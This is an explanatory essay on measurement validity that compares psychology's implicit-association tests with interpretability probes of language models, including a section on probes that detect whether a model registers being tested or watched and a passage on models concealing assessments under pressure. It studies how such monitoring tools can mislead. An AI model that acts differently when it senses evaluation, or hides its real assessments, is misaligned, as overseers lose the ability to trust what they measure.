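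To show that a model withholds an assessment because of pressure, a researcher would need an experiment like the fourth study by Payne and colleagues. The researcher would keep the acts, the question and the probe the same and change only the reason to give a pleasing answer. One prompt could say that the user told the lie and hopes for approval, and another that a stranger told it. Suppose the margin separated right from wrong for the stranger but not for the user. If the probe separated them equally well for both, concealment would be a reasonable explanation. If the probe's separation also disappeared for the user, the pressure would have changed the model's internal reading of the case as well as its answer.

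## Does the reading stay the same when the measurement is repeated or rebuilt?

Suppose one probe returns "wrong" for Maya's lie and a second probe, built just as reasonably, returns "acceptable". The gap between the first probe and the model's verdict would then be partly an artifact of how that probe was built. Psychologists face the same doubt when people get a different IAT score the second time they take the test or a different result on a similar task.

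### How stable are IAT scores?

The IAT is fairly consistent within one session, where its internal consistency averages 0.80 over 257 estimates. Its retest correlation averages only 0.50 over 58 estimates, so about half of the variance carries over to another occasion. The affect misattribution procedure has nearly the same averages (0.81 and 0.52). Evaluative priming is less reliable on both measures, at 0.53 and 0.26.

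Self-reports are more stable than implicit measures. Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017) tested the same people more than once in the two studies reported in *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*. The average correlation over time was 0.54 for implicit measures and 0.75 for self-reports of the corresponding attitudes. Both kinds of measure had similar internal consistency, so noisier trials within a session can't explain the difference.

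A retest correlation describes a whole group, and one person's score can be very imprecise. Cummins and Hussey estimated this imprecision by randomly resampling a person's trials 2,000 times and recalculating the score each time. On a race IAT, a D score of 0 had a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.38. Project Implicit used to describe such a score as no bias, but it is compatible with a moderate bias in either direction. A "moderate" score of 0.35 had an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. These intervals cover only error within a session, so a score from another day could differ by more.

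Repeating the test helps. In three studies with 960 people, Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai, in *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, found that about half of the variance in IAT scores reflected lasting differences between people. When they averaged several IATs per person, the variance shared with self-reports roughly doubled. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected gain in reliability from averaging k tests that correlate with each other at r:

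reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If r is 0.5, the average of two IATs has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of four has 0.80. Averaging raises reliability because each new session has fresh error, and the errors tend to cancel.

### Does the attitude change, or is the test noisy?

A low retest correlation could also mean that people's attitudes really change between tests. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) looked for the source of the instability in six datasets covering 2,036 people who had taken a race IAT twice, some in one browser session and others up to two years apart.

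The analysis used a statistical model that treats each key press as the result of several processes. A respondent may detect the correct key, and an association between a group and "good" or "bad" may also push them towards a key. If the two conflict, the respondent may or may not overcome the association. The model estimates the probability of each process from the pattern of correct and incorrect responses.

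Elder and colleagues then checked whether each estimate stayed similar between occasions and whether a single session had enough data to estimate it. For the second check, they generated artificial responses from each person's estimates, ran the model on those responses, and correlated the new estimates with the originals.

| Process | Consistency between occasions | Correlation with re-estimated values |
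|---|---|---|
| Detecting the correct key | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Associating white people with "good" | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Associating Black people with "bad" | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Overcoming an association | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Sorting accuracy was therefore the most stable part of people's performance, though the test isn't meant to measure it. A simpler model gave the same pattern, with consistencies of 0.44 to 0.49 for accuracy and 0.23 for associations. Both models use errors but not speed, so their figures don't apply directly to D scores.

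Elder and colleagues conclude that the associations either depend on the context or are stable but poorly measured. They can't tell which, because even the re-estimated values were only moderately close to the originals. The time between tests made little difference to how consistent the associations were. That counts against a slow drift in attitudes, though six datasets are few for such a comparison, and attitudes could still fluctuate from hour to hour.

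### Do different implicit tasks agree?

Psychologists can also keep the attitude the same and change the task. In Laukenmann and Calanchini, *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures*, 372 students did three tasks that test whether people associate Black men with danger. In the weapon identification task, they saw a man's face for a fifth of a second and said whether the next picture was a gun or a tool. In the shooter task, the face and object appeared together, and the students had to "shoot" only if the object was a gun. The third task was an IAT with faces, guns and tools.

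Earlier studies found weak agreement between these tasks, but the tasks also differed in their pictures, time limits and length. Laukenmann and Calanchini gave all three tasks the same faces and objects, a 700-millisecond time limit and 240 main trials.

The analysis splits performance into two probabilities. C is the probability that a student responds correctly through control, and A is the probability of a "gun" response when control fails. A student therefore mistakes a tool for a gun with probability (1 − C) × A. In the weapon task, the average C was 0.75, and the average A was 0.54 after a Black face and 0.46 after a white one, which gives error rates for tools of 0.25 × 0.54 = 13.5% and 0.25 × 0.46 = 11.5%. The measure of racial bias is the difference in A, here 0.08, which produces less than one extra mistake in 40 trials. With so few informative errors, it is hard to tell one student's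 bias from another's.

| Pair of tasks | Correlation of control (C) | Correlation of racial bias |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon task and shooter task | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Weapon task and IAT | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Shooter task and IAT | 0.65 | 0.11 |

A student who was accurate on one task was usually accurate on the others, but the IAT's bias scores had no clear relation to those of the other two tasks. The intervals for the correlations of 0.16 and 0.11 both reach 0.49, so a moderate relation is still possible. The IAT may differ because it makes people sort faces by race, while the other tasks let them ignore the faces.

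Laukenmann and Calanchini also compared two versions of the IAT. The bias score for objects was 0.14 when a block contrasted Black faces with white ones. When separate blocks contrasted each group with a blank outline of a face, the two groups' scores differed by only 0.01. Both designs are reasonable ways to measure the same stereotype, and a researcher who ran only one would have missed the discrepancy.

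Implicit tasks sometimes agree more closely than this. Cunningham and colleagues compared three that agreed well after correction for measurement error, but two of those were versions of the IAT, which makes agreement more likely.

### Are the scores measuring places instead of people?

Some psychologists accept that individual scores are unstable but deny that this is a fault. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, argues that attitudes depend partly on the situation, so a good measure of them should too. Jost compares an IAT score to a blood-pressure reading, which coffee or exercise can change, though several readings still give a reasonable picture of the person. According to Jost, many IATs have retest reliability at least as high as blood-pressure readings people take themselves. This comparison supports repeating the test rather than relying on a single score.

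*The Bias of Crowds* (2017), by Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg, proposed that implicit bias is better understood as a feature of situations than of individuals. They restate their evidence in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (2021). In data from 18 college campuses, individual students' scores on two tests correlated at 0.25, while the campus averages correlated at 0.72. When Payne and colleagues shuffled the students into random groups, the correlation of the averages fell to about the individual level. The stability of the averages therefore depended on real differences between campuses.

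A place's average implicit bias also correlates with the share of its population that was enslaved in 1860, according to *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, a presentation hosted by the National Academies. The correlation is 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states.

Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that ordinary measurement error would produce the same pattern. Suppose that campus accounts for 2% of the variance in students' scores and the other 98% is random. Two scores from the same student would then correlate at only 0.02. But averaging 200 students divides the random variance by 200, so the campus averages would correlate at

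0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/200) = 0.02 / 0.0249 ≈ 0.80

A tiny difference between groups is enough to give very stable averages. That difference could come from the campus itself or from the kind of student who goes there, and the correlation would be the same.

Connor and Evers found an even smaller group difference in data from Project Implicit. Average bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and the weekday averages had a retest correlation of 0.95. Yet the day of the week explained only about 0.01% of the variance in individual scores, while people's own earlier scores explained 6%. Connor and Evers argue that the stability of averages doesn't show where bias is located, because by that standard bias would be a feature of weekdays.

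Payne and colleagues do not find this absurd, since a small weekday difference in discrimination across a whole country could matter. They also say they claimed only that situations differ more reliably than individuals do, not that situations cause more variance. On that reading, the two sides agree about most of the facts, but they still disagree about why some students score consistently higher. Connor and Evers attribute this to the students, while Payne and colleagues point out that students stay in the same surroundings from day to day and may, for instance, walk past the same Confederate monument. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people who move, or change the surroundings.

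Both sides of this dispute accept that a single person's score contains a lot of error, and that matters more than the dispute itself to anyone who wants to overrule a particular answer. We can't infer what one student thinks from a stable campus average, and we likewise can't infer how the model judges Maya's lie from a probe's stable average over 1,000 moral cases.

### Why running a probe twice proves nothing

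A second IAT is a new sample of a person's behaviour, but running a probe again on the same text adds no information. The model computes the same hidden state and the probe applies the same weights, so the score is the same apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. The retest correlation is 1, as it would be for a probe with randomly chosen weights, and the average of 100 runs is the score from the first run.

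A more useful question is whether another reasonable probe would give the same answer. In the earlier two-number example, the weights were (2, −1), and Maya's lie, at (2.5, 1), scored 1.5, or "wrong". Now suppose a second researcher chooses different but equally sensible vignettes. Those labelled "wrong" average (3, 2) and those labelled "acceptable" average (2, 1). The new weights are (1, 1), and the constant that puts zero halfway between the averages is −4. For the same hidden state,

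s = 2.5 + 1 − 4 = −0.5

so the second probe reads "acceptable". For the returned wallet, at (1, 1.5), the second probe's score is −1.5, and the two probes agree.

Researchers compare two sets of weights with cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To calculate it, they multiply the matching weights, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

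(2 × 1 + (−1) × 1) / (√5 × √2) ≈ 0.32

Each probe would give the same reading for Maya's lie however many times it was run, so only comparing the probes shows that the reading depends on the choice of vignettes.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists already have a method for this kind of problem, generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It treats a score as the product of many choices that a researcher could reasonably have made differently. Each kind of choice is a facet. The facets could include the day, the words and the type of task for an IAT, and the training texts, the prompt wording and the layer for a probe. The researcher measures the same things under many combinations of choices and works out how much of the variance comes from each source.

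Some sources of variation matter more than others. If a new wording raises every model's score by 0.1, the ranking of the models stays the same. The ranking can change if the wording raises one model's score and lowers another's, which statisticians call an interaction.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, uses the theory to ask how reliably probe scores rank models. For k wordings and n sets of test items, the reliability is

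Eρ² = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording)/k + V(model × items)/n + V(rest)/(k·n)]

V(model) is the variance from real differences between models, and the two terms with "×" are interactions. Eρ² runs from 0 to 1, like an ordinary reliability coefficient.

The formula shows which kind of extra data is worth collecting. Suppose the four variances are 1, 10, 1 and 4. With one wording and one set of items, the reliability is 1/16, or about 0.06. With unlimited items, the last two terms vanish but the 10 remains, so the reliability rises only to 1/11, or about 0.09. With unlimited wordings, the 10 and the 4 vanish, and the reliability rises to 1/2.

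### What happened when one researcher changed the wording

Noël studied probes for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build such a probe from the difference of averages between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. The method does not specify how to word the announcement, so each team chooses its own wording.

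Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use. In one of the test descriptions, the model reads that human supervisors are watching the session. One of the ordinary-use descriptions is of a private chat that nobody records. Noël paired each test description with each ordinary-use description, which gave 36 pairs. Every pair was attached to the same tasks, so any difference between the resulting probes had to come from the wording.

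Across ten models, two probes built from the same wordings but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. Probes built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who rebuilt a probe with new tasks to check it would find almost perfect agreement and might wrongly conclude that the wording did not matter either.

Changing the wording also changed which models appeared most aware of being tested. Noël scored each probe by how well it separated 400 other prompts, measured as the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at its best layer. The table gives the scores for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All three rows use the same description of a test and differ only in the description of ordinary use.

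| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the first wording, larger models look more aware of being tested, but with the third, the smallest model looks most aware. Across the 36 pairs, the correlation between the score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. This range includes both the positive correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 and the negative one that Manek found in 2026.

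Each wording reliably produced its own result, even though correlations based on four models are usually too unstable to interpret. When Noël split the 400 prompts in half, the 36 trends in one half closely matched those in the other, with a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the shorter test.

In this design, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test items. With one wording and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Adding test items to a single-wording study would therefore do little to make its ranking of the models more reliable.

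The 0.8% needs careful interpretation because reliability depends on how much the measured things differ. If the four models were about equally aware of being tested, even an excellent probe would show little variance between them. The figure also comes from one family of models. In two others, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the model's share was 3.2% and 13.1%, though the interaction between model and wording still exceeded it in both. For OLMo-2, Noël calculates that a researcher would need ten wordings to reach a reliability of 0.80.

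Small technical choices also mattered. Noël implemented the same published method in 12 ways, varying details such as the layers searched and the treatment of blank spaces and line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source, so a later researcher could follow the published description closely and still get a different score.

### Would moral probes hold up any better?

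No comparable study of moral probes seems to exist. Noël included a second concept, the refusal of harmful requests, but only to check separately whether the scores beat those of meaningless directions. Many moral probes use the same method of subtracting one average from another, so they could have the same problem, but nobody knows how badly it affects them.

Noël's percentages describe comparisons between models, so they can't fill this gap. Maya's lie calls for comparing cases within one model, so V(case) would replace V(model) in the formula. Moral cases can differ enormously, from returning a wallet to murder, which would tend to raise the reliability. Two probes can also point in quite different directions and still agree on clear cases, as the two probes above did on the wallet. A similarity of 0.37 between moral probes would therefore be a reason for caution, but it would not show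 that their verdicts usually conflict.

A wording that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change how acts rank from better to worse, but it can move a borderline act's score across zero and so change whether the act is labeled "wrong" or "acceptable". Generalizability theory has a separate, stricter coefficient for absolute judgments like these labels. In Noël's main design it was 0.014, compared with 0.018 for ranking.

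A researcher could test a moral probe by building perhaps ten versions from different vignettes, question wordings and layers, and running them all on the same cases. Their scores would first need a common scale, such as one where the average "wrong" vignette scores 1 and the average "acceptable" one scores −1. Suppose the ten scores for Maya's lie averaged 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 95% of such probes would score her lie between −0.7 and 1.3. Like the interval around an IAT score of 0, this range includes both verdicts, so the first probe's "wrong" would be a weak reason to overrule the model's "acceptable". If the standard deviation were 0.1, the range would be 0.1 to 0.5, and nearly every version would score the lie as "wrong".

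## Do the scores measure what they are named after?

Ten versions of a probe could all score Maya's lie as "wrong" because they respond to deceit instead of wrongness. This might happen if their training vignettes contained many wrongful lies and few harmless ones. Agreement among the probes wouldn't reveal the error, because they all share it. To find it, a researcher has to separately vary the things the score might be measuring, such as deceit and wrongness, and see which of them the score follows.

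### Comparing attitudes and methods

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the standard way to do this in 1959. Researchers measure at least two attitudes or traits, each by at least two methods, and arrange the correlations in a multitrait–multimethod matrix. Suppose a group of people answer questionnaires and take IATs about two preferences, one for flowers over insects and one for cats over dogs. These invented numbers show how their scores might correlate:

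| | Flowers, questionnaire | Cats, questionnaire | Flowers, IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, questionnaire | 0.20 | | |
| Flowers, IAT | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Cats, IAT | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Measuring the same preference in two ways gives correlations of 0.50 and 0.45, which is evidence of convergent validity. Measuring different preferences in different ways gives only 0.10, so the preferences are nearly unrelated. The two IATs correlate at 0.30 even though they measure different preferences. The excess over 0.10 probably comes from the shared method, for instance because some people switch between sorting rules more easily than others.

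The flower IAT does well here because it correlates more strongly with the flower questionnaire (0.50) than with the cat IAT (0.30). If the correlations were reversed, the score would reflect the task more than the preference.

A low correlation between one IAT and one questionnaire could mean that people have two attitudes or that one of the tests measures a single attitude badly. To show that the IAT measures a separate, implicit attitude, psychologists need at least two kinds of implicit measure on the same topic, and these should agree with each other better than they agree with self-reports. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, complains in *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019) that the inventors of the IAT claimed in 1998 that it measured something distinct from self-reports (discriminant validity) without making such a comparison. In one of their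 own experiments, with 32 Korean and Japanese American students, a simple self-rating correlated better with the IAT (0.59) than with another self-report (0.43).

Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, gives correlations from a much larger study that included both the IAT and evaluative priming:

| Topic | Self-rating and IAT | Self-rating and priming | IAT and priming |
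|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Political orientation | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

If the IAT and priming both measured an implicit attitude that self-ratings miss, the correlation between them (last column) should be the highest, but it isn't for any topic. However, priming is less reliable than the other two measures, which lowers its correlations. After correcting for typical reliabilities of 0.90 for self-ratings, 0.80 for the IAT and 0.53 for priming, the IAT correlates about as well with priming as with self-ratings for race (about 0.37 each), while priming and self-ratings correlate at about 0.22. For politics, the IAT still correlates more strongly with self-ratings (0.74) than with priming (0.58). So the table offers no good evidence of a separate implicit attitude, but it doesn't rule one out for race.

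### One attitude or two?

Schimmack's main critique, *The Implicit Association Test: A Method in Search of a Construct* (2021), relies on latent-variable models. A latent variable is a quantity that can't be measured directly, so researchers use a statistical model to estimate it from what several tests share. A test's loading is its correlation with the latent variable, and Schimmack treats the square of the loading as the proportion of the test's variance that is valid.

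If two tests have nothing in common except one latent variable, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Schimmack's 2019 preprint applied such a model to the data that Cunningham and colleagues collected from 93 students. The standard race IAT had an average loading of 0.47 on a general racial attitude, and the Modern Racism Scale had one of 0.40:

0.47 × 0.40 ≈ 0.19

A single attitude can therefore produce a correlation of only 0.19 between an implicit and an explicit measure, because neither measures it well. In this model, the attitude explained about 22% of the variance in the IAT scores (0.47²).

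The preprint then used a dataset that Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello had collected, with many measures of racial attitudes, political orientation and self-esteem. A dual-attitude model used one latent variable for the explicit measures and another for the implicit ones. A single-attitude model used one latent variable for all the measures and added a factor for what only the different versions of the IAT shared. For race, the two models fitted almost equally well, at 0.975 and 0.973 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit.

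The two models fit equally well, so fit gives no reason to prefer either. In the dual-attitude model, however, evaluative priming loaded only weakly on the "implicit" variable, and the affect misattribution procedure grouped with the self-reports. The "implicit" variable was therefore mostly what several versions of one test had in common. For politics, the implicit and explicit variables correlated at 0.89, so an implicit political orientation can differ only a little from the one people report.

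In the published paper, Schimmack estimates that racial preferences explain about 20% of the variance in the race IAT. The figure for the political IAT is 64%, and for the self-esteem IAT it is low but varies between studies. These estimates depend on the model and the sample. In the preprint, the estimate was 55% for the political IAT and, using data from the 2008 US presidential election, about 35% for the race IAT.

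Much of the valid variance came from whether a person's score was above or below zero. In the preprint, this explained 38% of the variance in stated political preference, and the exact size of the score added 7 percentage points. For race, the figures were 4% and 6 points. Schimmack concludes that explicit measures are more valid than the IAT on every topic studied, though combining an IAT with other measures of a sensitive attitude can still help reduce measurement error.

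### What the replies dispute

In *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?*, Vianello and Bar-Anan (2021) reply that other defensible modelling choices lead to different conclusions from the same data. They accept that the IAT has not been fully validated but consider it the best available candidate for measuring a person's automatic judgments.

Their main disagreement with Schimmack is about method variance. Schimmack writes in an online draft, *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham* (Replication Index, 2020), that their model assumes one method factor affects implicit measures on every topic. His model also lets two versions of the race IAT share some variance that is specific to race IATs. If a model doesn't allow for this, agreement between the two versions counts as evidence of an implicit attitude. In his 2021 rejoinder, Schimmack reports that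 his more flexible model fits better with fewer parameters overall. He also points out that in the rival model the political IAT loads negatively on the IAT's own method factor, which Vianello and Bar-Anan don't explain.

The better fit suggests that race IATs share something extra. Schimmack calls it "method variance", but it could also be an attitude that only the IAT detects. Against that idea, the preprint found that interracial contact was related to the general racial attitude but not to this extra variance. The extra component is also too stable to be passing noise. In a six-year study of more than 3,000 medical students, race IAT scores from different years correlated at 0.37 to 0.40, but their correlations with ratings of warmth toward the groups were only 0.17 to 0.20. That stability could come from a sorting habit, cultural knowledge or a separate attitude.

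In *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure of Automatic Cognition?* (2021), Benedek Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham instead regard Schimmack's results as compatible with several existing theories. A test could measure how an attitude operates automatically even if a questionnaire measures the same attitude when people have time to think. They add that evidence of validity can come from outside multitrait–multimethod studies, and that different uses of the IAT may call for different standards.

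Schimmack answers that many researchers, including these three, have written about implicit attitudes as something distinct from reported ones, and asks why anyone should use an IAT to measure what a cheaper questionnaire can measure. The reply by Kurdi and colleagues justifies using the IAT to study automatic responses. It doesn't justify using an IAT score to correct a person's stated attitude, because the score would have to contain information about the attitude that the statement lacks.

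### A personal attitude or knowledge of the culture?

Even a stable IAT score that differs from a person's self-report may not measure an attitude. In Karpinski and Hilton (2001), *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, scores on an IAT about apples and candy bars did not correlate with people's stated preferences. Exposing participants to new associations changed their IAT scores but not their stated attitudes. Few people have a reason to lie about liking candy bars, and most know from experience whether they do. Karpinski and Hilton suggested that the test measured the culture's praise of apples, whether or not the respondent shared it.

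Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, refine this idea. Someone with a peanut allergy may know that most people enjoy peanuts, and that knowledge can make it easier to sort "peanut" with pleasant words. Olson and Fazio call such associations extrapersonal because they don't contribute to the person's own evaluation. The distinction depends on whether an association affects how the person evaluates the thing, so an association learned from the culture can still be part of their attitude.

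Olson and Fazio cite two patterns in support. About 80% of white participants showed some negativity toward Black people on the IAT, compared with about 50% on priming measures. Black participants showed no preference for their own group on the IAT, although they did on other implicit and explicit measures. Olson and Fazio also devised a "personalized" IAT to reduce extrapersonal associations. White participants showed less prejudice on it than on the standard IAT, and in other experiments it correlated more strongly with self-reports. But the stronger correlation could also mean that the personalized version is more like a questionnaire.

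Nosek and Hansen, in *The associations in our heads belong to us* (2008), used 107,709 responses from 158 samples to test whether IAT scores reflect knowledge of the culture rather than a person's own attitudes. They asked people how warmly they felt toward, for example, Black and white Americans, and how warmly they thought the average person felt. People's views of the culture were related to their IAT scores, but their own stated attitudes accounted for that relationship. People also did not share a single view of the culture. In one sample, their estimates of the average person's racial preference varied more than their own preferences did.

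This is strong evidence that perceptions of the culture don't explain why one person scores higher than another, but it can't show whether the culture raises everyone's score. If media coverage added 0.3 to every respondent's D, all the correlations would stay the same, but a person who would have scored −0.1 would score 0.2 and appear slightly biased. Olson and Fazio's comparison of 80% with 50% could reflect such a shift, although a zero on an IAT may not mean the same thing as a zero on a priming task.

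In a review, Uhlmann, Poehlman and Nosek (2012) found that automatic associations are related to feelings, judgments and behaviour in ways that fit personal attitudes better than cultural knowledge. They warn that evidence of cultural influence can't settle whether the associations reflect attitudes or knowledge, because both accounts predict it.

The task itself offers another explanation besides the recoding described earlier. Olson and Fazio recount a 2001 experiment by Jan De Houwer in which British participants sorted British and foreign names. They found it easier to pair British names than foreign names with pleasant words, even though the British names included a mass murderer's and the foreign names included Einstein's. Because participants had to sort by nationality, their scores depended on the category labels and hardly at all on the people named. A score for "attitude to foreigners"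 may therefore be of little use in predicting how someone would react to a particular foreigner.

### Why bias on an implicit measure is not implicit bias

A test's name can also lead people to treat its score as the thing they want to explain. *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) defines bias as an effect of social cues, such as race or gender, on a person's behavior, and calls it implicit if the person is unaware of that effect. Suppose a café manager calls the police about a Black man waiting for a friend and would not have called about a white man. The bias is implicit only if the manager doesn't realize that race influenced the call.

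Bias on an implicit measure is an effect of such cues on responses in a test that psychologists conventionally call implicit. Most people who take the IAT soon notice that they are slower and make more errors under one pairing. Because they are aware of the effect that the test records, a high score is bias on an implicit measure but not an instance of implicit bias.

Gawronski and colleagues consider several other meanings of "implicit" that might justify the equation. Defining it as "indirect" would include many tasks that nobody calls implicit. Defining it as "based on simple associations" conflicts with the evidence that scores also reflect how two things are related. Defining it as "automatic" requires evidence for each test, and a response can be unintended or hard to control without being unconscious. They list 21 instruments that researchers describe as implicit and find no property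 that explains why they are grouped together.

Their argument also implies that if psychologists infer a person's implicit bias from biased behaviour, they can't then use the bias to explain that behaviour, because the explanation would be circular. The claim that the manager was unaware also needs separate evidence, which an IAT score does not provide.

### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

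Researchers usually name a probe after the labels it was trained to recover and cite its accuracy as evidence that the name fits. But Klein used two artificial scores to show that a perfectly accurate score can still respond to a nuisance attribute, such as whether someone cries. Klein also tested whether real probes do this.

The experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, the target was whether a restaurant review praised or criticized the service, and the nuisance was whether it praised or criticized the food. Klein arranged the training data so that the target and nuisance matched in 90% of the examples. Each setting had 70 ordinary probes, which differed in training method, training settings and layer.

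To test what the probes had learned, Klein used edits that changed only the nuisance, such as rewriting the comments about food and leaving those about service alone. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change this causes in the score, divided by the average gap between the two target classes:

sensitivity = (change in score when only the nuisance changes) / (gap between the target classes)

If the scores for reviews of good and bad service differ by 2 points on average, and rewriting the food comments moves the score by 1.2 points, the sensitivity is 1.2/2, or 0.6. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose accuracy (AUROC) was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

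| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity in Qwen | Sensitivity in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For biographies of surgeons and nurses, 65 of Qwen's 70 probes were as accurate as the best one, but changing a person's gender shifted some of these probes' scores more than four times as much as others'. More accurate probes weren't reliably less sensitive. The correlation between the accuracy and sensitivity rankings ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the experiments.

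The training data caused most of the problem. In ordinary product reviews, writers use first-person words about equally often whether they are pleased or annoyed. When Klein selected training reviews in which first-person words went with negative opinions, the probes learned those words more strongly than negation, even though negation accompanies negative opinions in ordinary reviews. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect.

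A researcher can also choose better probes by testing them on conflict cases, where the nuisance suggests the wrong answer. Among ordinary probes in the three settings with a clear problem, this reduced average sensitivity to the nuisance by 0.02 to 0.15 and lowered AUROC by at most 0.012. Removing the directions associated with the nuisance before training helped more. These remedies only work for a nuisance that someone has thought of. Klein's edits were also imperfect, as two language models that reviewed the accepted edits to negation judged that 12% to 22% of them had also changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text.

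Useful conflict cases for a moral probe would include harmless lies and cruel remarks that are true. Maya's lie could be such a case, because it contains deceit but may not be wrong.

### Control tasks and floors

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. For moral labels, the researcher could flip a coin for each verb, so that every vignette with "stole" is labelled heads and every vignette with "lied" is labelled tails. A probe that scores 95% on the moral labels and 90% on the coin flips is probably good at memorizing verbs. Scores of 92% and 55% are better evidence that the hidden states distinguish the moral classes in a simple way.

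A floor checks how much of a probe's success is available from the text without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, estimates it by predicting the same labels from a simple description of the input, such as counts of short sequences of words or letters. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The share of the space between them that the probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

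Suppose a moral probe is 90% accurate and the ceiling is 100%. If predictions from word counts alone are 85% accurate, U is 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33. If they are only 50% accurate, U is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

Garg recalculated several published results this way. Some probes that detect whether a statement is true were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. Word and letter sequences alone predicted those labels with 97% to 99% accuracy, so the probes' success on these statements showed little about the model. When Garg tested on Spanish–English translations instead, the floor set by word and letter sequences fell to 49%. The probes still reached 97%, which gives a U of 0.94, so wording could no longer explain the result.

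Other probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and economic status from the hidden states of Llama 2 with 94% to 98% accuracy. Predictions from the text alone were 92% to 98% accurate, because the conversations had been written to reveal these attributes. This left the probes so little room to do better that the test can't show whether the model has an internal representation of its users, and Garg does not conclude that it lacks one.

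A high U would show that a moral probe uses more than simple features of the wording. The extra information could still be about harm, sadness or social disapproval instead of wrongness, so Klein's edits are still needed alongside a floor.

### Moral content, judgment and the word "morally"

Reblitz-Richardson's probes detect moral themes rather than wrongness. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. But Reblitz-Richardson notes that this similarity may reflect emotionally striking content in general, which the comparison set did not control for.

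Liga and colleagues designed controls for a related ambiguity. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, elicits a judgment of conduct and contains the word "morally". A model component that affects the answer could respond to any of these features. To separate them, they wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words. In moral pairs, one version is morally worse, such as mocking a crying child instead of comforting one. In other normative pairs, one version is worse by a standard of prudence, manners, taste or evidence. In descriptive pairs, the versions differ in how good a thing or situation is, with no judgment of anyone's conduct.

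Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept the 227 whose ratings matched the design. They showed each pair to 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, both with and without the word "morally". They examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To measure a head's effect, they copied its output from one version of a pair into the other and recorded how much the answer shifted.

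An earlier search had identified ten "moral" heads in each model, but these heads also contribute to other kinds of judgment. With the word "morally" in the prompt, they accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on other normative pairs (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. The models apparently use largely the same components to judge a theft, a rude interruption and a foolish shortcut. The heads' role also extends beyond judging conduct. Without "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect on phrases in which something good or bad simply happened to a person.

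Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are directions from a separately trained dictionary for describing hidden states. The features that had seemed to detect moral content responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. A researcher who compared moral prompts containing either word with neutral prompts containing neither could easily have mislabeled those features.

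The models did distinguish morality from other standards. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", each model favoured the human raters' choice of standard in 81% to 92% of cases. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing information about the category weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, more than it weakened other verdicts. So a model can represent that something is a moral matter while relying mainly on a general sense of better and worse to judge it.

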